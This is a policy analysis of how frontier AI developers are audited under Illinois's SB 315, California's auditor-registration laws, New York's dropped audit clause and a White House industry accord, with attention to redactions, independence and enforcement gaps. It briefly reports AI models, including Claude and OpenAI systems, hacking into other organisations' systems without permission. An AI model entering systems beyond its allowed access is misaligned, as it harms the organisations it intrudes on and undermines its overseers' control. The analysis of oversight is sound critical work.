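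Some critics of the OpenAI investigation went further and wanted investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes in the United States. Such investigators would not depend on companies to invite them back. They would still come across trade secrets and security weaknesses, so someone would have to decide what to publish, but the company under investigation would no longer make that decision.

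Short of that, a developer and an evaluator could agree on an expiry date for each redaction. Information that would help a competitor this year may be common knowledge in two years. The evaluator could then publish the full evidence behind its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the unredacted report go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator who had read METR's full findings on Anthropic could at least say whether the missing passages were as commercially sensitive as Anthropic claimed.

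## Illinois: an annual audit required by law

METR could review Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies invited it. From January 1, 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. No auditor has worked under the Act yet, so its wording is the best evidence of what it might achieve.

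### Which developers need an audit

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Later training of a model counts towards the computing threshold, so a company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning exceeds it.

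The revenue threshold exempts startups, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A company that raises billions from investors and sells almost nothing could train a very capable model without having to be audited.

Missing audits should at least be easier to spot in Illinois than among New York City employers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check whether each company on the list has an audit report.

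### The audit clause, piece by piece

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such experts for earlier projects could probably qualify. Illinois has not adopted California's approach of a state register of auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

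The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. A developer therefore cannot hire a firm it partly owns or offer a bonus for a clean report. But the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. An auditor can serve the same developer indefinitely, and one that reports a failure may lose next year's work. Gujarat's old rules for pollution auditors were stricter on paper in some ways, but those auditors still reported false readings.

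The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, but it may impose security rules. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and leave without copies or notes. These rules are sensible for a document that would help a thief steal a model, but they seriously hinder an auditor who has to compare months of access records or defend a finding that the developer disputes.

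The clause covers "materials" and does not mention interviews or direct use of the models. METR learned a good deal from talking to Anthropic's employees, so a careful auditor would want the contract to include a right to interview employees.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
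- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The description of methods may be the most useful item for outside readers, because it would show if the auditor had only read policies. The Act sets no assurance level, so an audit limited to reading policies might still be lawful. It also sets a deadline for publishing the report once the developer has it, but none for finishing the audit.

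Lawmakers changed this clause a good deal in eight days. The first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, would have started the audits in 2027 and required the auditor to list "any identified instances of noncompliance", but it had no rules on the auditor's competence or financial ties. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbour from being the auditor (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026).

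The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) rewrote the bill on May 19. It added the missing rules, postponed the audits by a year and narrowed the list of failures to "material deviations". An auditor should be free to ignore a form filed one day late, but now a firm that the developer pays will decide which failures are material. Schweikert reports that the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans all contributed recommendations or requests, but doesn't say who asked for which change.

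### What the state gets to see

Law firms' summaries differ on whether Illinois officials will receive the full audit report or a redacted copy. The enacted text supports Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), who describe a redacted copy in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the state receives the full text, because it distinguishes the developer's published, redacted version from "the audit report" given to the state.

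Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply. The draft of May 11 would have let officials who asked read everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold, but the rewrite removed that right.

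The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. These limits are tighter than those in METR's agreement with Anthropic, but they may differ little in practice, because Anthropic could probably have justified many of the same redactions as protecting trade secrets.

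The developer has to keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The Act also exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps during a lawsuit.

### How a developer can pass with a weak promise

The Act requires the audit to cover compliance only with Section 10, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act, as do Levi and colleagues. Section 10 covers the developer's safety framework, its public reports on new models, its regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reporting serious incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers fall under separate sections, which the audit does not cover.

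The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

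In the framework, the developer describes how it approaches ten subjects related to this risk, including how it keeps unreleased model weights from being changed or stolen. The developer must then follow the framework, but the Act sets no minimum standard for its contents.

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it keeps unreleased weights on password-protected servers and reviews the list of people with access once a year. The list has 900 names. The auditor confirms that the servers require passwords and that the annual review took place, and reports that the developer has substantially complied.

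A second developer promises that no more than 20 employees can copy its weights and that two people must approve every copy. The auditor finds that 26 people had access for two months. That is probably a material deviation, so this developer faces bad publicity and perhaps a fine, even though its weights are much harder to steal than the first developer's.

The second developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less next year. The developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the Act sets no test for how good the justification must be. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. A developer that finds a gap this way could improve its security before the first official audit or rewrite the promise to match what it already does.

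Publicity is the main restraint on this kind of retreat. Customers, employees and journalists can compare the old and new frameworks, and a company that raised its limit from 20 people to 900 would be pressed to explain why. Publicity works less well when the original promise was vague. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical commitment that no auditor could find a company to have broken: "we may also solicit external expert input".

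The audit is better suited to catching a developer that misdescribes what it does. Anthropic chose to let METR compare its public and private reports, but an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the unredacted documents. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, but that ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a dispute like METR's with Anthropic over the factor of two would probably not end in a fine.

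### From a bad finding to a fine

A bad audit does not itself break the law. To fine the second developer, the attorney general would have to go through several steps:

1. The auditor reports that 26 people had access to the weights, and the developer sends the state a redacted copy within 30 days.
2. The attorney general reads it and decides whether the lapse is worth pursuing. Nobody else can sue under the Act.
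3. The attorney general brings a civil action, arguing that the developer failed to comply with its own framework, which is one of the violations the Act lists.
4. If the court agrees, it sets a penalty according to how serious the violation was.

The case could easily fail to get started. A finding about who can copy the weights concerns cybersecurity, so the developer may be able to redact it. The attorney general would then see only a note that the developer had removed a passage on access controls for security reasons. The developer could not lawfully publish a summary claiming full compliance, but officials would need a reason to suspect the summary was false.

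They might get one from an employee, because the Act protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. The Act doesn't require the auditor to report anything directly to the state, and the developer's confidentiality rules may forbid the auditor from doing so. Lawmakers could close this gap, without revealing anything useful to a thief, by having the auditor, rather than the developer, tell the attorney general in one sentence whether the unredacted report describes a material deviation.

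Cooley expects the reports to matter more than this, and warns developers that an audit may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in other lawsuits. The firm sells advice on such risks, but its warning is plausible for findings that are not redacted. The risk could also make developers more guarded with their auditors, and Cooley advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process.

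The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005 and 0.015 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, five times the highest of these percentages.

The same maximum applies to a developer that skips the audit. A thorough audit of a frontier developer could well cost more than $1 million, so the fine alone may not persuade a company that expects an embarrassing result. A large company would probably worry more about having openly broken a safety law, particularly if it wants to sell to governments or banks. The Act's penalty section provides only for fines and does not allow the attorney general to block a model's release or make the developer follow the auditor's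 recommendations.

A developer may follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the Illinois audit requirement if the state agency has designated it as a substitute. The agency can designate only federal rules that require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could also override the Act. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois adopted the Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

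### The objection that there are no standards or auditors

The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) told an Illinois House committee on May 26 that the audit clause was impossible to obey, because nobody had developed generally accepted standards for auditing the safety of frontier models and no one certified or licensed the auditors. It said companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a fine of up to $3 million. NetChoice wanted lawmakers to delete the clause, or at least wait until a study found that the standards and auditors existed.

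According to Schweikert, a representative of the industry group TechNet also objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive burden on firms with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold addresses most of that concern, although Kudon replied that $500 million would not be much for an AI company as the industry grew.

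In its testimony, NetChoice criticised a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child-safety risk, but the enacted law contains neither. NetChoice's complaint about missing standards does apply to the law.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that developers, auditors and regulators have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will itself create demand for auditors and methods. It also argues that the audit is modest, since the auditor only has to check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The center suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what a proper audit involves.

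The second answer is stronger. An auditor can count the people with access to a server without an agreed theory of AI risk, and accounting firms already do similar work for SOC 2 reports. Auditing is harder when the promise concerns the model itself. If a framework commits the developer to test "rigorously" whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor has to decide what rigorous testing means, and specialists may disagree.

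Extra time might not produce standards. The EU's standards for high-risk AI were late even though the EU had formally requested them, and Illinois has asked nobody to write any. If there are still no standards in 2028, audits will probably go ahead, with each developer and its auditor deciding together what counts as best practice. This could help a developer that wants a lenient auditor, because there would be no agreed method to show that the auditor had done too little, although NetChoice presents the lack of standards as a danger to developers.

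OpenAI and Anthropic, which the law is meant to cover, both testified in favour of the bill, so they evidently did not consider the audit impossible. They also had their own reasons to support it. OpenAI said it wanted the states to move towards a common national standard, and the companies may prefer a modest law in Illinois to stricter ones elsewhere. Kudon complained that the audit clause worked against that goal, because the industry had hoped California, New York and Illinois would adopt the same rules.

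### The audit clause New York dropped

New York considered a similar audit a year earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, was introduced on March 27, 2025, with a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The attorney general could have read the auditor's unredacted report on request. Fines could have reached 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion could have been fined up to $50 million, then $150 million.

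A revised text from the New York State Senate kept the audit but changed the maximum fines to $10 million and $30 million. The next revision, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no audit clause. This version became law on December 19, 2025, as shown by the bill number in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

The audit requirement disappeared from New York's bill before the legislature passed it, so Governor Kathy Hochul did not remove it. Some later accounts misdate the removal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the law signed in December still required audits and that amendments removed them in March 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also writes that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement.

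Hochul did weaken the law in other ways. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes a draft in which the governor crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text almost identical to California's. The March 2026 amendments removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, the amounts Illinois later adopted.

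It is less clear who wanted the audit clause removed. The Senate's announcement mentions millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology companies, and the NYU center blames "heavy industry influence". Both descriptions are plausible, but neither identifies a company that asked for this change.

The Illinois draft of May 11, 2026 repeated long passages of New York's abandoned audit clause almost word for word, including the auditor's right to unredacted materials and the duty to list any noncompliance. It left out New York's rules for the safety document that the auditor would check. Those rules required a developer to state its commitments in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had kept them. They also required security measures to be reasonable and to appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. A New York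 auditor would have had grounds to fail the developer with 900 names on its access list, although the developer could have argued about what "reasonable" meant.

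## California: deciding who may audit AI

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire auditors, but it lets each developer judge whether its auditor is competent. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 gives the same agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

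The laws' requirements fall on auditors, and a developer that never hires one breaks neither law. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out any duty to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing or operating an AI system in the state. Some press coverage suggests that the laws do more. For example, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

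### Which audits need a registered auditor

Both laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer hires a firm to check that it restricts access to its model weights as its framework promises, the check looks like a covered audit, even though no law required it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier, narrower draft that set standards for audits carried out under state statutes.

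A laboratory that counts how often a camera misreads road signs probably doesn't need to register, because it is measuring a product, and no California law sets a limit on misread signs. A team that attacks a chatbot to test the safeguards described in the developer's framework is a harder case, because safeguards might count as "systems". The ban on unregistered auditors applies to any "person", so read literally it could also cover a developer's own staff checking the company's controls. The agency can issue regulations and should probably settle these questions before 2029.

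The registry could also affect audits for Illinois. A developer may well use the same framework for both states, so a firm that checks it for Illinois would also be examining controls required by California law. That firm may need to register in California from 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

### What auditors must disclose

An auditor registers by giving the agency its contact details, any accreditations, the California laws it audits under, and a description of its services in 500 words or fewer. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it must also submit its standard procedure, naming the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, though the auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure.

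The law does not require the agency to test applicants' competence. An unqualified person could probably get a registration number, although they would break the law's competence rule by accepting work they couldn't do. Because auditors must display the number in their advertising, customers might easily mistake it for a sign of quality. The agency's website will state that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors' advertisements do not have to.

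After each covered audit, the auditor must give the auditee a signed report containing the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and suggested fixes for each deficiency where appropriate. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This requirement is useful because an auditor who saw only written policies would have to disclose that.

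However, the report goes only to the auditee. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, whereas Illinois requires at least a redacted copy. A developer could therefore announce that a registered auditor had examined its security without disclosing the gaps the auditor found.

### Independence, and an exception for accountants

AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

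- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the auditee.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the auditee in the matter under audit.

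Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as a forbidden tie, so developers can still choose and pay their auditors. The law also does not require them to change auditors after a few years. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law lets an auditor start negotiating for such a job the day after finishing the audit, so it does little to address Bak-Coleman's worry that evaluators go easy on a possible future employer.

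Licensed accountants can satisfy both the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. This spares accounting firms from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules, and the profession's code also requires independence and competence. But financial accountants wrote much of that code for their own work, and a firm can't use it to judge whether its auditors know enough about data poisoning to audit a model.

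Small specialist groups may find registration harder to afford. The agency estimated that the 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but allows the agency to charge less, so the legislature could subsidise the scheme.

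### What happens to a bad auditor

AB 1405 sets no fines. If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why and give it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

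Removal from the register would be a severe punishment for a firm that earns its living from these audits, but it can't deter someone who never registered. The law bans unregistered people from selling covered audits but sets no penalty for doing so. Prosecutors would have to use another law, perhaps California's general rules against unlawful business practices.

The agency's express power to investigate also depends on receiving a complaint. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring-tool law and received very few. A developer that gets a clean report it didn't deserve has no reason to complain about its auditor, and outsiders won't see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 sensibly forbids auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report violations.

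### What IVO status adds

Under SB 813, an auditor applies to become an IVO and submits its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

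The law also tells the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must take these grounds into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
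- lapses in cybersecurity

METR's security incidents show why the last ground matters. But if the agency punished every reported lapse, evaluators would have a reason to hide them. The agency would do better to judge how an IVO responded to a lapse.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer. SB 813 sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. Any registered auditor can conduct a covered audit, so being designated an IVO mainly helps an auditor's reputation, unless another law or a large customer starts to require an IVO.

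### How the legal shield and the commission disappeared

The original bill offered developers a much stronger reason to seek certification. Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a lawsuit even if the plaintiff proves the rest of the case. For example, if the developer of a certified diagnostic tool had carelessly skipped a test and the tool had missed a patient's tumour, the patient would have lost the case unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

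The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) calls this an "immunity shield" and argues that immunity weakens the incentive to take care. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought it would be one of only a handful of bodies to qualify. Under the bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree about lawsuits, both opposed it.

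Many developers would surely have volunteered for certification under these terms. But they would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the consequences of its mistakes. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, but that would not have helped the people already injured.

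Lawmakers retreated from the defence in stages, as the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. They first replaced it with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, so a plaintiff could have won by proving otherwise. They then removed the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. By June 2026, the commission was to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

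The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested that working groups could develop the standards for the commission. The final law keeps the working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but drops the commission and both standards. The agency only has to identify and consider existing standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

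Under the June version, the commission would have had to consider whether a would-be IVO could assess a system's security and robustness. In another change, which got less attention, the enacted criteria mention only "risks", so an organisation could qualify without showing that it can test whether a model withstands attack. The agency can still ask organisations to show this when it writes the detailed criteria.

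The remaining legal protection is a rule of evidence. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer of the diagnostic tool could show the jury a good audit, and the patient's lawyer could answer that the auditor never looked at the skipped test. A bad audit could help the patient, so a developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to commission an audit.

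### Auditors first, audits later

Californian lawmakers had tried to require audits several times. A draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, and a draft of a 2025 chatbot law also required regular audits. Lawmakers removed both requirements before the bills passed. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked adequate standards or rules of professional conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may do them.

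That is a good reason to regulate auditors first, but a firm has little reason to hire specialists and pay a registration fee if nobody has to buy its audits. Demand may come from Illinois, or from SB 1119, a bill on children's companion chatbots that includes independent audits and that California's legislature also passed in 2026. It could also come from Congress, where a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would make large frontier developers retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff.

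OpenAI endorsed both California laws on the day Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company would rather have Congress require technical assessments and set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications and security, but that California can prepare the way. Lehane says OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now backed, and attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Anthropic also supported both laws, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, though the article mistakenly describes the abandoned commission as part of SB 813. In June, Anthropic had proposed mandatory independent evaluation and suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators and pooling the money to pay them.

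The two companies give up little by supporting these laws, which impose no duties on developers. But both also backed the Illinois law, which does impose duties on developers, so their support was probably more than symbolic.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the association argued that they would set up a separate regime in California while national and international standards were still developing, which could make regulation more fragmented. TechNet had argued similarly against the commission, pointing to different proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

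This objection was stronger against the commission, which could have written technical standards that conflicted with those elsewhere. SB 813 now directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for similar requirements if those audits also meet its own. Auditors might still have to register in one state, get a licence in another and follow different conflict-of-interest rules in each. That burden would be heavier for a small nonprofit than for an accounting firm with an office in every state.

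### Certifying people or licensing firms

Virginia may go further than California. Its HB 797 directs a state commission on technology and science to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The advocacy group expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing can require auditors to prove their competence before they take any work, whereas California's registry mostly records what auditors say about themselves. The EU already examines notified bodies before they approve products.

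Specialists disagree about how to test a frontier model, which makes it hard to write a good licensing exam for auditors. If Virginia based its exam on today's checklists, it might license firms that are good at paperwork and exclude researchers who find unexpected faults. A licence limited to narrower work, such as auditing access controls, would avoid much of this problem.

The British government considered similar options in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance. It looked at accrediting audit firms and certifying their methods, but thought the lack of settled standards made both difficult for now. It preferred to start by certifying or registering individual auditors. A group of experts and industry bodies would first draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an auditor needs. The government also announced an £11 million fund to support new assurance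 methods.

Certifying individuals has a practical advantage in a field this small, because a registered firm could keep its registration after its only expert on model theft leaves, whereas an individual's certificate goes with that person. But a certified auditor's employer would still be under pressure to keep clients, so the British approach would also need rules for firms, much as ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certification bodies.

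### When the state should do the audit itself

All these schemes assume that private organisations will do most of the auditing. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, the 2024 study that described the drawbacks of publicly appointed private auditors, draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries to argue that whether governments should do the work instead depends on how dangerous a failure would be, how sensitive the auditor's information is, and how much it costs to verify the company's claims.

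For advanced AI, the study recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, security and black-box tests, where there is more experience from other industries to draw on. For example, a private firm could check who has access to a developer's weights. A government laboratory would help test whether a model without its safeguards could assist in making a biological weapon, because the testers may need classified knowledge and their results could be dangerous.

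This division seems sensible, but a public body might also need to take part in the most important security audits, because stolen weights could be as dangerous as an unsafe model. The study's evidence comes from case studies of other industries, so it can't show that public auditors would find more faults in AI systems than private ones.

Public bodies can also do the job badly, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring-tool law and Gujarat's understaffed pollution regulator show. Government auditors don't rely on developers for repeat business, but they depend on politicians for their budgets.

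According to the study, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, and they would need extensive access to models and facilities. SB 813 and AB 1405 give California's agency no right to inspect a developer's model. The highest estimate of the registry's cost is $10 million a year. If the agency could spend all of that on specialists at $200,000 each a year, it could employ 50.

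## The White House commitments: a promise to hire auditors

At the White House on September 29, 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which they promised to bring in outside auditors. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's current term for AI. No rules set out who may do the audits the companies promised. California, by contrast, regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

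### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed too. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
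2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

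The clause about hacking responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

The promise of outside assessment is only one sentence long, and the auditor judges whether the controls do what the company intends. Monitoring software could therefore pass even if the company intends it to check only one in every hundred AI agent sessions, much as a weak safety framework can pass an Illinois audit.

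The fourth layer could be valuable if it works. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have asked why executives dismissed the warnings. But the committee's power depends on who can replace its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who tried to delay a release over his objections would risk being replaced.

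Zuckerberg was also the accord's main architect. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch, that Huang gathered support for it, and that administration officials reportedly helped with the text. The companies to be audited therefore had a large part in writing the terms, which may explain why a page of text was enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

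### The dates set in December

The September text had no timetable. On December 3, the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, and the White House published the dates that evening. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
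- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The December statement lists SpaceX where the September accord listed xAI, and Musk runs both companies. Only the board meeting is an aim; the White House said the signatories had "committed" to the January standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 6, no company appeared to have announced which auditor it would hire under the accord.

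Counting from the day after the meeting, the companies had 19 working days to hire an auditor. The EU's Code of Practice gives a search for evaluators lasting 20 working days as an example, so a company that started looking in December would be rushed. But the companies had known since September that they would need someone, and some already work with outsiders, as Anthropic does with METR. It is unclear whether METR would count, because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" while the December statement mentions only an auditor. METR also does not take payment from companies it reviews.

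The order of the deadlines causes a more serious problem. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards for the controls it will check. It could usefully spend January learning how the company works, but it could also end up helping to write the standards and then judging its own work. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, which would be too early to review whether the company has complied with them.

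The White House also described the auditor's task differently in December. The accord has an outsider assess whether the company's controls work, but the December statement says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors models every day becomes one of the controls, so someone else would have to audit that monitoring. The press statement may just be loosely worded, but each company will have to choose one meaning when it writes the contract.

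### What an auditor could still get away with

Writing in Fortune, Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could pay a consultant to read its safety policies for three days, while the other could give a team of specialists three months with its engineers, access logs and unreleased models. Both would have hired an external auditor by December 31.

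Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, defined criteria, and independent review of the assessor's work. She adds accreditation "where appropriate" as another check on an assessor's competence and impartiality. The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so the company would gain customers if developers had to avoid unaccredited assessors.

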